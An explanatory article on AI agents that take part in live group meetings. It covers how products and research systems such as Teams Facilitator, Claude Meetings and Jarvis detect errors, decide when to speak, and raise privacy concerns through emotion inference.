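# AI agents in live group conversations: flagging insights, reading emotions, and the benefits and risks for participants

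## What it means for an AI to take part in a live conversation

An AI agent in a live group conversation is software that follows the discussion and can contribute to it, for example by answering a question or correcting a figure. A notetaker only records or transcribes a meeting and summarises it, without contributing while people talk. Agents reached mainstream office software in 2025 and 2026, when Microsoft announced Facilitator for its Teams meeting software (October 2025) and Anthropic announced Claude Meetings for Google Meet (November 2026). Both run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict words in sequence and can therefore write summaries, answers and plans.

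In an imaginary video call, six colleagues are working out the budget for a staff conference, and one of them, Tom, says that last year's conference cost $40,000. An agent with access to the company's accounts posts in the chat that the accounts show $52,000. Ten minutes later, a second agent privately messages the chair that Priya seems frustrated.

Anyone on the call can check the message about the money. Tom can open the accounts, and if the agent has used the wrong year's figure, someone will probably notice. Once the figure is confirmed, the remaining questions are mostly practical, such as whether the correction was worth an interruption and whether the group will now stop checking figures for itself. The message about Priya's frustration is harder to check. The agent estimated it from her words, voice or face, and only she could confirm it, but she doesn't know that the chair has received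 the message. If the estimate is wrong, the chair may start to treat her as a difficult colleague without grounds. If it is right, she may still have had reasons to keep the feeling to herself, so accuracy settles little of the argument about whether the agent should have sent the message.

### From sound to contribution

Both agents produce their messages in roughly the same way, starting with capture. The meeting platform sends them an audio stream and, in some products, video or the contents of a shared screen. The agent misses anything that isn't in the stream. Syracuse University's guide for its users, *Meeting Summaries with Claude*, warns that automatic transcripts cover only the main meeting room, so they omit anything said in breakout rooms unless somebody reports it back. For notes of in-person meetings, Microsoft tells iPhone users to turn off voice isolation, which favours the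 nearest voice and suppresses other sound. The agent can also miss typed remarks. In *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams*, Microsoft product manager Rustemeyer (2025) lists a known limitation: Facilitator's notes use only the transcript, not the meeting chat.

Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. It can get names, jargon and numbers wrong, and if it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", an agent may correct a mistake that nobody made. Whoever turns on Facilitator during a meeting has to select the meeting's language, and according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, the agent generates no notes if people speak a different one. If they switch between languages, the notes cover only the parts in the selected language. The guidance gives no error rates. A plain transcript also leaves out tone, so a sarcastic "great, another delay" reads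 as good news.

Software must then match each part of the text to a speaker. When everyone joins from a separate device, the platform can do this by account. When several people share a microphone, the software has to tell them apart by voice, which is harder if they sound alike or talk over one another. A wrong name in a summary can assign someone a task that a colleague volunteered for. The damage can be greater when the agent acts on behalf of the person speaking. Claude can look things up in the apps that each participant has connected to it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026), Claude asks for a person's permission the first time and treats a yes as lasting, but when the request is spoken, it asks every time to confirm who is speaking. Presumably Anthropic does not yet trust speaker identification enough to rely on it alone when opening someone's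 files.

Next, the language model receives the running transcript, its instructions and often other material, such as search results or company documents. (Microsoft calls supplying this material "grounding".) The model can produce a statement that neither the transcript nor the documents support. In its application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, Microsoft concedes that it is hard to block all biased or ungrounded output. The model can also misclassify a remark, such as by listing as a decision an idea that someone only suggested. And it may lag behind the conversation. Facilitator takes a few minutes to start showing notes, and it ticks off agenda topics at intervals rather than as soon as the group moves on.

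The agent's output reaches people as a chat message, a synthetic voice, something on a shared screen or a private message. A spoken remark takes the floor, meaning the right to speak at a given moment. A chat message avoids this, but people may not read it until the subject has changed. A private message disturbs only its recipient, and the others don't know that this person now has information they lack. Even a correct answer can reach the wrong audience. Anthropic points out that everyone on a call can see an answer in the chat, which matters if the answer came from one person's files.

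Early errors can carry through to the end. As a made-up example, if four stages each handled 97 remarks in 100 correctly and failed independently, about 89 in 100 would come through intact (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Real stages are not independent. A good language model can often work out from context that "fifty" should have been "fifteen". But it can also write a fluent, confident correction based on the misheard number, and the group won't be able to tell from the wording that anything is wrong.

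### Kinds of agent

A reactive agent answers only when someone addresses it. A proactive agent decides for itself when to contribute, and any unrequested message, remark or signal it sends, to the group or to one member, is an intervention. *ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) classes Copilot in Teams and AI Companion in Zoom, which people can query during meetings, as reactive. Reactive agents help when people want them to and otherwise stay silent. However, people have to know what to ask, and nobody on the conference call would have asked for a check on a figure they all believed.

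Zhou and colleagues built a proactive agent for small group conversations. One member of the group wears a mixed-reality headset, which displays text over their view of the room. The system analyses everyone's speech and nonverbal behaviour, estimates when the wearer could use help, and displays a suggestion that the others cannot see. In an evaluation with eighteen people in six groups, most found both the content and the timing helpful, though some said they got help they did not need or got none when they needed it.

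Some interventions take hardly any judgement. Facilitator posts a reminder halfway through a meeting and another before the end, which requires only a clock. Pointing out something the group has missed should be treated separately, because a badly judged correction can send the discussion the wrong way, while a badly timed reminder is only a nuisance.

Agents also differ in what they offer. A contributor adds facts or ideas to the discussion, as the agent in the $52,000 example did. A facilitator manages the process, for instance by summing up or drawing out members who have said little. Despite its name, Microsoft's Facilitator does some of both, since it runs the timer and answers factual questions from the web.

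Emotion inference, a system's estimate of what a person feels, can be part of any of these designs, including a notetaker that produces output only after the meeting. The estimate may come from face, voice, posture or words, so it does not require a camera. It goes further than sentiment analysis, which only classifies the tone of words as positive, negative or neutral. Office 365 IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024), a post on a blog for Microsoft administrators, describes how Copilot in Teams inferred participants' emotions from what they said. Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) explains that Microsoft has since blocked such answers for all users.

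### Claude Meetings and Teams Facilitator

Anthropic launched Claude Meetings in beta in November 2026 for customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. For now it works only in Google Meet, where Google's own assistant, Ask Gemini, is on by default (Google, 2025). Claude joins the call as a visible participant. People address it aloud or in the chat, and it answers in writing unless someone changes the setting.

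Anthropic illustrates this with a team planning a customer event. Someone tells Claude to start a document, and it writes up what the team has said so far while the talk goes on. Someone else asks what last year's event cost. Claude asks for that person's approval to look it up, then posts the figure in the chat and compares it with the current plan. Later, again on request, it puts the schedule on a whiteboard and shares a recap. Unlike in the imaginary conference call, a person asked for the figure. Every contribution in the example follows a request, so Claude Meetings, as Anthropic describes it, is a reactive contributor with a built-in notetaker that writes up notes and action items.

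Claude saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what appeared on screen, but no audio. By default, it does not join calls with guests from outside the organisation. Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, adds that companies on Team plans have the feature unless an administrator disables it, while on Enterprise plans an administrator must enable it. Some customers with stricter data requirements, including those on Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, cannot use the beta.

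Facilitator does more without being asked. It looks for an agenda in the invitation and meeting notes, and if it finds none, it prompts participants to define their goals. It shows a countdown, alerts people when the meeting overruns, and tags absent colleagues in the chat when their names keep coming up. If participants discuss writing a document, it offers to draft one and waits for someone to accept. Participants with a licence can also ask it questions in the chat. Everyone sees these questions and the replies, but a user's exchange with Copilot in the same meeting is private.

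Microsoft plans to go further and make Facilitator a proactive contributor that detects gaps in what the participants know. In a notice to administrators last updated on 12 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) says Facilitator will monitor the conversation in real time for "implicit or explicit information needs", search the web and post what it finds in the chat. For example, if no one responds to a factual question, Facilitator can answer it. Microsoft says that responses typically occur less than once per meeting, and a licensed user has to add Facilitator to the meeting first. Microsoft (2026) originally scheduled the first release for July 2026 but has pushed it back in stages to early February 2027, with worldwide release to follow by early March.

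It is not quite clear whether Facilitator will ask participants before it searches for an answer. In Microsoft's product roadmap (Microsoft, 2026), it posts an offer to find the answer and searches only once a participant selects "Yes". Microsoft's notice to administrators, revised a day earlier, does not include this step. An offer is still an intervention, since nobody requested it, but it lets the group decline before everyone sees a possibly wrong answer.

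Microsoft's notice and Rustemeyer's account of the existing product suggest that Facilitator will pick up confusion only when somebody puts it into words. The notice refers to participants who "ask questions or express uncertainty" and to the processing of meeting conversations, with no mention of cameras, faces or tone of voice. According to Rustemeyer, the existing Facilitator generates its responses from speech-to-text data about what people said. That account is older than the new feature, and neither text expressly rules out other signals. Press reports go further than the notice and suggest that the feature will observe people's faces or voices as well as their words. Moore (2026) wrote in the headline of *Microsoft Teams has a slightly creepy new feature* that Teams will "watch and listen to your meetings", and Windows Latest (2026) wrote that Facilitator would step in if a participant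 "appears or sounds confused".

### Benefits claimed and harms feared

The companies mainly argue that these tools help people pay attention and save time. Microsoft's *Transforming meetings* quotes Chanda Jensen, a product manager there, who finds it easier to listen and engage when Facilitator takes the notes. Microsoft also expects the knowledge-gap feature to reduce interruptions, and Anthropic advertises that work can begin before the call is over. Forlini (2026) was less sure, writing in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* that the new tools might automate a meaningful share of office work but could also "create mayhem" or run up costs on AI-generated material that nobody uses.

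In an early trial for ChatMuse with ten people, a researcher controlled the proactive suggestions by hand. One participant, whom a partner described as usually a bit silent, became more engaged when the suggestions were visible, but the partner also felt that this person sometimes interrupted their casual talk with something irrelevant. Another participant felt pressure to follow the suggestions despite knowing that they were only suggestions.

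Another fear is that group members may defer to a confidently worded AI message and keep contrary knowledge to themselves, or speak less freely because software is transcribing them. Emotion inference also raises fears of surveillance. Office 365 IT Pros remarked that a system that evaluates how happy someone is in a meeting sounds too much like Big Brother to many people. Microsoft decided to block emotion inference, but a reader of Office 365 IT Pros objected that colleagues will still make biased judgements about each other, now without a second opinion from AI.

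## How an agent finds something worth saying

In the imaginary conference call, the agent could correct Tom because his $40,000 figure conflicted with the company's accounts. Most remarks in a meeting can't be checked against a record like that. People guess, joke, disagree about priorities and leave some questions open on purpose. A proactive agent has to find the few moments when the group lacks something the agent could supply.

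In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) made this problem easier by limiting their agent to facts that can be checked against a document. Someone uploads the document before a Zoom meeting, and the agent, also called Jarvis, joins the call, compares the conversation with the document and speaks aloud. It doesn't search the web, and its designers tried to stop it from relying on what its language model learned in training. Anyone with the document can therefore tell whether a contribution was right.

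Oh and colleagues used a fairly small, openly available language model and did not want any single output from it to trigger an intervention. At most stages, code with fixed rules checks what the model proposes.

### Jarvis, stage by stage

Suppose that two researchers, Ana and Ben, are discussing a paper whose authors recruited 24 participants. Ana misremembers the number and says, "They had 40 people, so the effect is probably real." (The people and their remarks are made up, but the stages and thresholds are those of Jarvis.)

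Before the meeting, software splits the paper into sentences and numbers them. To cite the paper, the model has to give a sentence number, and the server looks up the wording. If the model gives a number that doesn't exist, the server drops it. This prevents the model from making up a quotation, though it can still choose the wrong sentence.

Jarvis then passes each new remark, apart from acknowledgements such as "yeah", to the monitor. This is a call to the language model that includes the numbered paper and the recent conversation. The monitor gives the remark one of six statuses:

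| Status | Example | Does it open a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | "They had 40 people." | Yes |
| Missing fact | "I can't remember how many people they had." | Yes |
| Misattribution | "They also tested it on children", when the paper mentions no children | Yes |
| On track | "They had 24 people." | No |
| Off topic | "Can we finish by three?" | No |
| Unanswerable | "How many were left-handed?", when the paper doesn't give this | No |

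The instructions strictly distinguish missing facts from unanswerable ones. The model may report a missing fact only if it can copy the words in the paper that answer the exact question, not just a passage on the same topic.

For Ana's remark, the monitor returns "incorrect fact", her words, the correct value (24) and the number of the sentence that contains that value. It also gives the issue a short name, "how many participants the study recruited". The name should stay the same however people phrase their remarks, because Jarvis uses it to recognise the issue when it comes up again.

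Jarvis doesn't speak yet. It adds the problem to a ledger of open problems with a count of one, and by default the count must reach two before Jarvis speaks. Research on conversation has found that people prefer to correct their own mistakes, and the delay gives them a chance to do so.

Now suppose Ben replies, "Forty is decent for a lab study." The monitor again reports an incorrect fact. Jarvis scores how similar the new problem's name is in meaning to each name in the ledger. It treats a score of at least 0.6 as a match to the same problem, so the count here rises to two.

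A separate call to the model, the self-repair check, looks for signs that the participants have already solved an open problem. A problem counts as solved only if somebody has stated the correct fact; repeating the wrong number, returning to the topic or admitting to having forgotten is not enough. This check matters because errors in speech often change as the conversation continues. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, a 2026 paper on fact-checking audio, warns that a system that judges each turn separately misses the repairs and repetitions that change a claim over time.

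Nobody has said 24, so the problem stays open and the gate decides what happens. The gate is a fixed rule with no language model in it. It lets Jarvis go ahead if all of these are true:

- the count has reached two;
- the self-repair check has not closed the problem;
- at least six turns have passed since any earlier intervention or correction on this problem;
- Jarvis has not just given the same answer.

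In a final call, the model then writes a correction of at most 25 words and cites the sentence that supports it. If the citation is invalid, Jarvis uses the sentence the monitor found, or stays silent if there is none. In this example, Jarvis waits for an opening or, in another mode, for permission to speak, and then says something like, "About the participant count, the study recruited 24 people, not 40. You'll find this on page 5."

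In the other version of the conversation, Ben replies, "No, they recruited 24." The self-repair check marks the problem as solved, and a fixed rule tests this against the transcript. The correct value must appear in the last three turns, any numbers must match exactly, and the remark can't be a question. Ben's reply passes, so the problem closes before the gate runs and Jarvis stays silent. Jarvis would also stay silent if Ben said only "Hm, let me think about that" and Ana corrected herself a turn later, because Ben's vague reply would leave the count at one.

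The rules miss some of the ways people correct each other. If Ben asked, "Wasn't it 24?", the problem would stay open, even though coworkers often phrase corrections as questions. "Two dozen" would presumably fail too. Oh and colleagues give it as an example of wording that the model can understand but a text match can't, yet the final decision depends on the text match. In either case, Jarvis could correct a group that already had the right number.

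### Results in scripted conversations

To test these stages, Oh and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew what the agent should do. They took 180 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and had language models write discussions of each one between two researchers. The discussions run to 50,400 turns and contain 4,320 planted events, 24 per paper. Of each 24, ten are questions that the paper answers but the speakers don't, four are questions that a speaker answers, two are questions that the paper can't answer, four are errors that nobody corrects, and four are errors that the speakers correct. Comparing the two kinds of error shows whether the agent reacts to any error or only to uncorrected ones.

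Jarvis responded to 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected errors, usually within two turns. Its responses were at least partly correct 97% of the time for questions and 95% for errors. When a speaker had already answered the question or corrected the error, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. For errors, that figure excludes interruptions before the correction, which Oh and colleagues count separately. When the paper had no answer, Jarvis made one up 2.5% of the time.

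Jarvis's silence depends heavily on the delay and the self-repair check. When Oh and colleagues removed both and replayed errors that speakers go on to correct, Jarvis stayed silent in only 16% of cases and spoke before the speakers corrected themselves in 80%.

The response rate for errors is lower mainly because Jarvis missed many facts that a speaker took from a different paper and attributed to this one. These made up 117 of the 166 errors it let pass. An imported fact may contradict nothing in the paper, so the model has to detect that it is missing from a long document, whereas a changed number contradicts a particular sentence that the model can find.

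According to the system's logs, the monitor reported nothing wrong for 64 of the missed errors, and for 44 the gate waited for a second detection that never came. Oh and colleagues write that none of these were failures of comprehension, because Jarvis had the answer and did not speak. That doesn't seem to fit the 64 cases, since a monitor that accepts a false claim has misread either the claim or the paper.

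Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the responses were correct. It agreed with two human annotators more than 95% of the time on a sample of 100, so the scoring is probably sound. The conversations are a bigger concern because the transcript has no speech recognition errors, and the speakers make their mistakes plainly and in a regular pattern, which real people often don't.

### Results in live sessions

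Oh and colleagues then ran 14 Zoom sessions with 23 participants, in groups of two or three. Each group discussed one of two papers that its members had read. A member of the research team led every session and planted errors from a set of cards. The participants knew to expect errors but not what they were.

Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times and spoke 134 times. Most of the other 30 interventions expired or were replaced by newer ones. Of the 164, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right, and one, which Jarvis never spoke, was wrong. In some of the partly right cases, Jarvis calculated a drop in battery life from the manufacturer's advertised 6 hours rather than from the 5.48 hours in the paper.

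These figures describe what Jarvis had to say when it found a problem. It found fewer problems than in the scripted test:

| Problem | Total | Jarvis acted | A participant corrected or answered first | Nobody did | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 | 74% |
| Participants' own errors | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 72% |
| Questions and gaps | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 | 83% |

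The 32 errors that people made on their own are the best evidence here, because nobody wrote them for the test. The leader may have phrased the planted errors in ways that the monitor could easily catch, but Jarvis acted on similar shares of planted errors (62%) and unplanted ones (59%). The 32 errors are a small sample, though, and all came from discussions of just two papers.

Jarvis missed some problems because speech recognition garbled the words, or because one remark contained two problems and it dealt with only one. It also missed hedged guesses, such as "maybe forty or fifty people". More than a quarter of the errors in these sessions went uncorrected, so a group should not take Jarvis's silence as confirmation.

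### What grounding buys and what it excludes

Grounding a model in a document can help it make fewer serious mistakes. *CLAIMGATE*, a 2026 paper, tests this more cleanly than Jarvis because it compares the same model with and without the documents. Its system checks spoken claims about traffic stops against statutes and case law, and claims about allergies against official health guidance. On 141 legal claims, the model made five serious errors with the documents and 20 without them. Even with the documents, it was right only 80% of the time, so about 28 verdicts were wrong in some way. The researchers wrote the test claims themselves because they had no labelled recordings of real traffic stops.

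Grounding also lets people check the agent. In some parts of the live sessions, Jarvis opened the cited page on a shared screen and marked the passage. On a five-point scale, participants rated their ability to check where an answer came from at 4.65 with this display and 2.26 without it. Their trust in the answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74. Participants always did a part without the display first, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the agent. The trust was mostly justified, since the cited page and passage pointed to the right evidence in 84 of 87 cases. But five of the 23 participants did not report looking at the source when it was on the screen, and a citation can reassure people who never read it.

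A correct citation shows only that the document contains the statement. If the accounts in the conference call were out of date, the agent would "correct" Tom with a wrong figure, even though its citation was accurate. Jarvis can also miss facts that the document contains. When a number appears only in a table, Jarvis may have no sentence to cite and so drop the correction.

The larger drawback is that much of what a group needs isn't in any document. Jarvis can tell Ana that the study had 24 participants, but not whether 24 is enough to justify a follow-up study, which may be what she and Ben have to decide. A document also can't show that the group has chosen a poor strategy, that two members aren't addressing each other's points, or that the person who knows most has stopped talking.

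### Agents without an answer key

Some researchers have built agents for these problems. In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that looks for eight kinds of breakdown in a group's work, including conflict, plans with no owner or deadline, circular discussions, and conversations dominated by one perspective. The agent classifies the breakdown and then follows a short procedure for dealing with it, such as reminding the group of a forgotten constraint.

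It is hard to say how well this works, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a discussion is going in circles or making slow progress. Yang and colleagues assembled 3,244 moments from meetings, software discussions and synthetic chats, half labelled for silence and half for intervention. Language models supplied the first labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful ones. Another language model then judged the agent's choices. At the moments labelled for silence, the agent running on GPT-5.4 spoke 39.3% of the time, but the judge rated only 10.4% of its choices inappropriate. The agent therefore spoke against the label with the judge's approval at 29% or more of these moments. The judge also approved 65.2% of the replies from a basic chatbot that spoke every time. Either the labels were too strict or the judge was too lenient, and no document can settle which. Yang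 and colleagues treat the labels as a reference rather than as ground truth.

Other agents offer only facts but can take them from any source. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Scout in typed discussions among baseball fans who were forecasting games. A language model scores the recent messages for urgency, looking for a specific uncertainty, a claim that conflicts with known evidence or a gap that more information could fill. Scout then searches the web for several short facts, stores them with their sources and writes a conversational message from them. It answers direct questions quickly but waits for a suitable moment to offer background information.

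Groups with Scout forecast winners more accurately, but not total runs. This result can't establish whether a group needed any particular message. In one discussion, Scout pointed out that San Francisco's pitcher had done well in recent games. The group moved slightly towards San Francisco but still picked Boston, which won. The fact was relevant, but another relevant fact could have moved the group the other way. Scout has to choose among countless true statements, whereas Jarvis has to find a contradiction or an answer in one document. Scout's designers also had less reason to make it hold back, since they wanted it to contribute about as often as a person. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups.

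An agent can also misjudge whether a person can use a suggestion. In Zhou and colleagues' early trial for ChatMuse, the headset system, one participant received a prompt to ask about summer activities in California but said they didn't really know what summer there was like.

In an older approach, the model continually generates possible remarks and scores each one. For *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to hold group chats and then explain why they had spoken or held back. From the answers they derived eight criteria, including relevance, urgency, originality and whether a remark fills a gap in what the group knows. In their system, each new message or ten-second pause prompts a language model to retrieve stored background and write a few short candidate remarks, called "thoughts". The model then scores each thought from 1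 to 5 based on reasons for and against posting it. When anyone is free to speak, the agent posts the highest-scoring thought if its score passes a threshold.

The score also rises by 2% for each step that the agent has been silent. A candidate that starts at 3.4 reaches about 4.14 after ten steps (3.4 × 1.02¹⁰), which passes the 4.09 threshold that Liu and colleagues gave their most reserved agent, although the remark is no more useful than before. This increase makes some sense in casual chat, where a silent participant seems odd, but having been silent would be a bad reason for an agent to correct somebody's figures.

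Ten people compared simulated chats between AI participants, and 82% of the time they preferred this system to one that predicted who would speak next. This is evidence that the system produces more natural small talk, but it doesn't show that the system can find what a human group lacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that conversations without a clear objective have no standard measure of success. Oh and colleagues later used a similar system to write the ordinary talk around their planted errors.

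Relevance was the reason people gave most often in the 2025 interviews, but it is an easy test to pass when deciding whether to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models gave for contributing to a chat and found that 93% cited relevance alone.

### How false alarms add up

An agent has to decide at every turn whether to speak, and at most turns it has nothing worth saying. Even a low rate of false alarms can therefore produce a noticeable number of interruptions. If a conversation has *n* turns an hour and the agent wrongly intervenes in a share *p* of them, it raises *n* × *p* false alarms an hour on average.

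The chats that Wang and colleagues collected give a rough value for *n*. They contain 2,194 turns in 35 typed conversations of 15 to 25 minutes each, or about 190 turns an hour if the average was 20 minutes. Spoken meetings may well have a different rate. The scripted test of Jarvis gives a value for *p*. It included 180 conversations of 60 turns in which nobody made an error or left a question open, and Jarvis spoke 51 times in these 10,800 turns, a rate of 0.47%. At 190 turns an hour, Jarvis would make 0.9 unneeded interventions an hour. If they occurred independently, the chance of at least one in an hour would be 59%.

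An agent with a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt needlessly about twice an hour. One that correctly stayed silent on 95% of ordinary turns would still interrupt nine or ten times an hour for no reason. Microsoft expects Facilitator to typically respond less than once per meeting, which allows very few false alarms, since one response in 190 turns is already a rate of 0.5%.

The share of interventions that are useful also depends on how many real problems there are. In a meeting with no errors, every correction would be a false alarm. Suppose instead that an hour-long meeting contains three uncorrected errors and the agent catches 77% of them, or 2.3 on average. At Jarvis's false-alarm rate, about 28% of the agent's interventions would be unneeded. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that share would rise to 45%, and with a rate of 5% it would rise to 80%, even though the agent would catch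 just as many errors.

False alarms in this sense can be true statements. In the live sessions, 21 of the 164 interventions gave a fact that someone had already stated. Jarvis was repeating itself in 11 of them, and in the other 10 a participant stated the fact before Jarvis could. The sessions averaged about one and a half of these redundant interventions each. An ordinary meeting would probably have fewer, because the sessions were full of planted errors.

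Requiring two detections, as Jarvis does, can greatly reduce false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of turns and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag two given turns in a row only 0.25% of the time (0.05²). But its mistakes are not independent, because a monitor that misreads a sentence in the document is likely to misread it again on the next turn. Waiting for a second detection also meant that Jarvis never raised 44 errors it had detected once.

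How cautious an agent should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *PRISM*, a 2026 paper on proactive agents, notes that false alarms reduce trust and demand attention, while misses deprive people of timely help. Its agent estimates how likely someone is to need help and to accept it, and sets its threshold for speaking according to these harms. In the simplest version of this reasoning, an agent that puts the probability of a real problem at *q* should speak if *q* × (harm from a miss) is greater than (1 − *q*) × (harm from a false alarm). If a miss is three times as harmful, it should speak whenever *q* is above 25%. That threshold might suit a group checking a contract before signing it. It should be much higher in a brainstorming session, where a wrong figure may do little harm and an interruption can end a train of thought.

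## When and how it speaks up

Suppose the agent in the imaginary conference call has found the correct figure, $52,000. It still has to decide whether to contribute, at which turn (a turn is one person's uninterrupted contribution), and by what channel. If the group is only reminiscing about last year, the correction may not be worth making. If the correction is worth making, it will do more good when the group starts to build a budget on Tom's $40,000 than while Priya is halfway through describing a venue. A spoken correction interrupts everyone, whereas a private message lets Tom correct himself or ignore it.

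### How people judged the timing of a message

To study timing alone, Wang and colleagues gave AI models a finished message and asked where in the chat it belonged. Their test, PITCH, uses the 35 typed chats mentioned earlier, in which 89 people in groups of two to four planned trips and events or discussed research. After each chat, the members reread it and wrote factual messages that could have helped them, 384 in all. They then judged where each message should have appeared and could revise their answers after seeing one another's.

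This produced 1,091 judgments. In each, a participant chose an ideal turn after which to insert the message and an acceptable window, from when the message first becomes relevant to when it is last useful. Participants could also say that a message should not appear at all, but they did so only 44 times, probably because the groups had written the messages to be helpful. PITCH is therefore much more informative about when an agent should speak than about whether it should speak at all.

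Group members all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% at least one turn was acceptable to everyone. Some messages fitted well at more than one point in the conversation. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to it much later.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations, under three conditions. In the live condition, the model receives the chat one turn at a time and chooses whether to insert the message now, and its first "yes" is final. In the delayed condition, it also receives the next five turns before choosing. In the third condition, it receives the whole transcript and picks one turn. The messages contain no phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would reveal where they belong.

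One of the real messages gave a group the train time from Boston to New York, about three and a half hours. To illustrate the scoring, suppose that Dana, Eli and Farah had a 52-turn chat, the median length, in which Boston came up at turn 9 and transport at turn 22. Dana's ideal turn for the message is 24, with a window from 22 to 28. Eli also chooses 24, with a window from 23 to 30. Farah chooses 27, with a window from 25 to 31.

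| The model inserts the message after | Someone's ideal turn? | In someone's window? | In everyone's window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 9 | No | No, 13 turns early | No |
| Turn 24 | Yes | Yes | No, too early for Farah |
| Turn 26 | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the main score, turn 24 is a success and turn 26 is a failure, even though turn 26 is the only one of the three that suits everybody. Matching an ideal turn is a strict test, and the window scores better indicate whether the group would have minded.

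### Why models speak too early

| Who decides | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, with five more turns in view | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, with the whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A turn chosen at random | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

(The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the members' windows overlapped.)

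With the whole transcript, a model can compare every possible place for the message. In the live condition, it must choose without seeing whether a better place comes later, and it often chooses too early. The models inserted the message before anyone's window had opened in 46.4% of cases, and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. Letting the models see five more turns hardly helped, presumably because the early messages came an average of about 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn.

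Part of this happens because the model must decide again at every turn, so small error rates add up, as they do with false alarms. Suppose the first window opens after 25 turns and a model has an independent chance of only 2.5% of wrongly outputting "yes" at each turn. It will be early 47% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁵ ≈ 0.47).

Waiting also seems to play little part in the models' decisions. Another language model sorted 4,349 of their written justifications for inserting a message. About 93% gave only the message's relevance as the reason, another 7% gave the timing, and 0.14%, or about six, included any consideration of holding off. But the sample covered only decisions to insert a message, so it left out any reasoning that led a model to wait. The instructions also covered only whether to insert the message now, and didn't mention that a later turn might be better. Wang and colleagues suggest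 varying the instructions to measure their effect.

Lay people who had not been in the chats did slightly better than the average model and were early less often (39.7%). It is unclear whether their lead is real. The paper gives the number of human placements as 192 in the main text and 331 in an appendix, and even with 331 the margin of error is nearly five points either way, about the size of the lead. The best live configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, easily beating the lay people. Choosing the moment live is hard for anyone, and the participants who set the standard did so in hindsight, without knowing how the chat would have changed if the message had arrived.

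### Timing rules in use

Working agents mostly follow simpler rules, such as a timer, rather than predicting the ideal turn. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings that steps in after eight minutes if anyone other than the host has spoken more than twice the average or less than half of it. Otherwise it steps in halfway through the meeting. After first giving someone feedback, it sends an update every four minutes. A timer is predictable but ignores what people are saying, so the co-host holds its feedback until the recipient's microphone has been quiet for at least five seconds.

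An agent can also compare a score with a threshold, as the agent built by Liu and colleagues does with its candidate remarks. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which applies their method to agents playing the party game Werewolf, defines each score. At 2, the agent would speak only in a noticeable pause that nobody else seems about to fill. At 4, it would speak as soon as the current speaker finishes, and at 5 it would interrupt. The scale combines importance and urgency, which can differ. For example, last year's conference cost may matter a great deal to the budget but can wait until Priya finishes her sentence.

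Liu and colleagues chose scoring after finding that models could not predict who would speak next. In the group chats they used, 95% of messages were open to anyone to answer. GPT-4o correctly named the next writer after 12% of these messages, no better than guessing, and after 70% of messages addressed to a particular person. A smaller model trained on the chats usually identified the open messages. Newer models may do better at predicting the next speaker, but a transcript doesn't show what the silent members are about to say.

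A third rule sets a gap between contributions. Scout, the agent that Schumann and colleagues tested with baseball fans, weighs the urgency of its information against how much conversation has passed since its last message, and it may collect more facts while it waits. It wrote 0.59 messages a minute, compared with 0.66 for each person, or two to three messages in a discussion of four and a half minutes. People wrote just as often with Scout as without it, though this was a typed chat, where nobody has to wait for a turn to speak.

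A minimum gap between all of an agent's messages can delay an urgent second correction. Jarvis, an agent that checks a conversation against a document, avoids this by applying its six-turn gap to each problem separately.

An agent also needs a rule for cancelling a message that has become unnecessary. Jarvis replaces a waiting message when it has a newer one, which happened to 13 of the 30 messages it never delivered in the live sessions. It doesn't cancel a message when a person has already supplied the fact. In one session that Oh and colleagues ran, the leader corrected a figure to "90 participants", and Jarvis gave the same number three seconds later. In another, it answered a question about Bluetooth after the group had moved on to a survey. One more check just before speaking could prevent both mistakes, but it would add a short delay.

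### Taking and yielding the floor

An agent that speaks aloud has to find an opening, and silence is an unreliable sign of one. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that pauses within a person's turn are typically longer than the gaps between speakers, so a long silence may only mean that someone is thinking. Jarvis waits until it has detected two seconds of silence, nobody is speaking, and the sound level has stayed low for about a third of a second. Oh and colleagues put the usual gap between speakers at roughly half a second to a second, so in a lively discussion somebody will tend to start talking before Jarvis does, and its correction may come too late.

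Jarvis stops talking when a participant has spoken continuously for half a second, which is long enough to ignore a passing "yeah". What it does next depends on how much it has already said:

- If it had spoken for less than two seconds, it starts again at the next opening.
- Between two and five seconds, it goes back to the start of the interrupted sentence and begins with "To finish my response".
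- After more than five seconds, it drops the rest, since the interruption may mean that people have understood the point or don't care about it.

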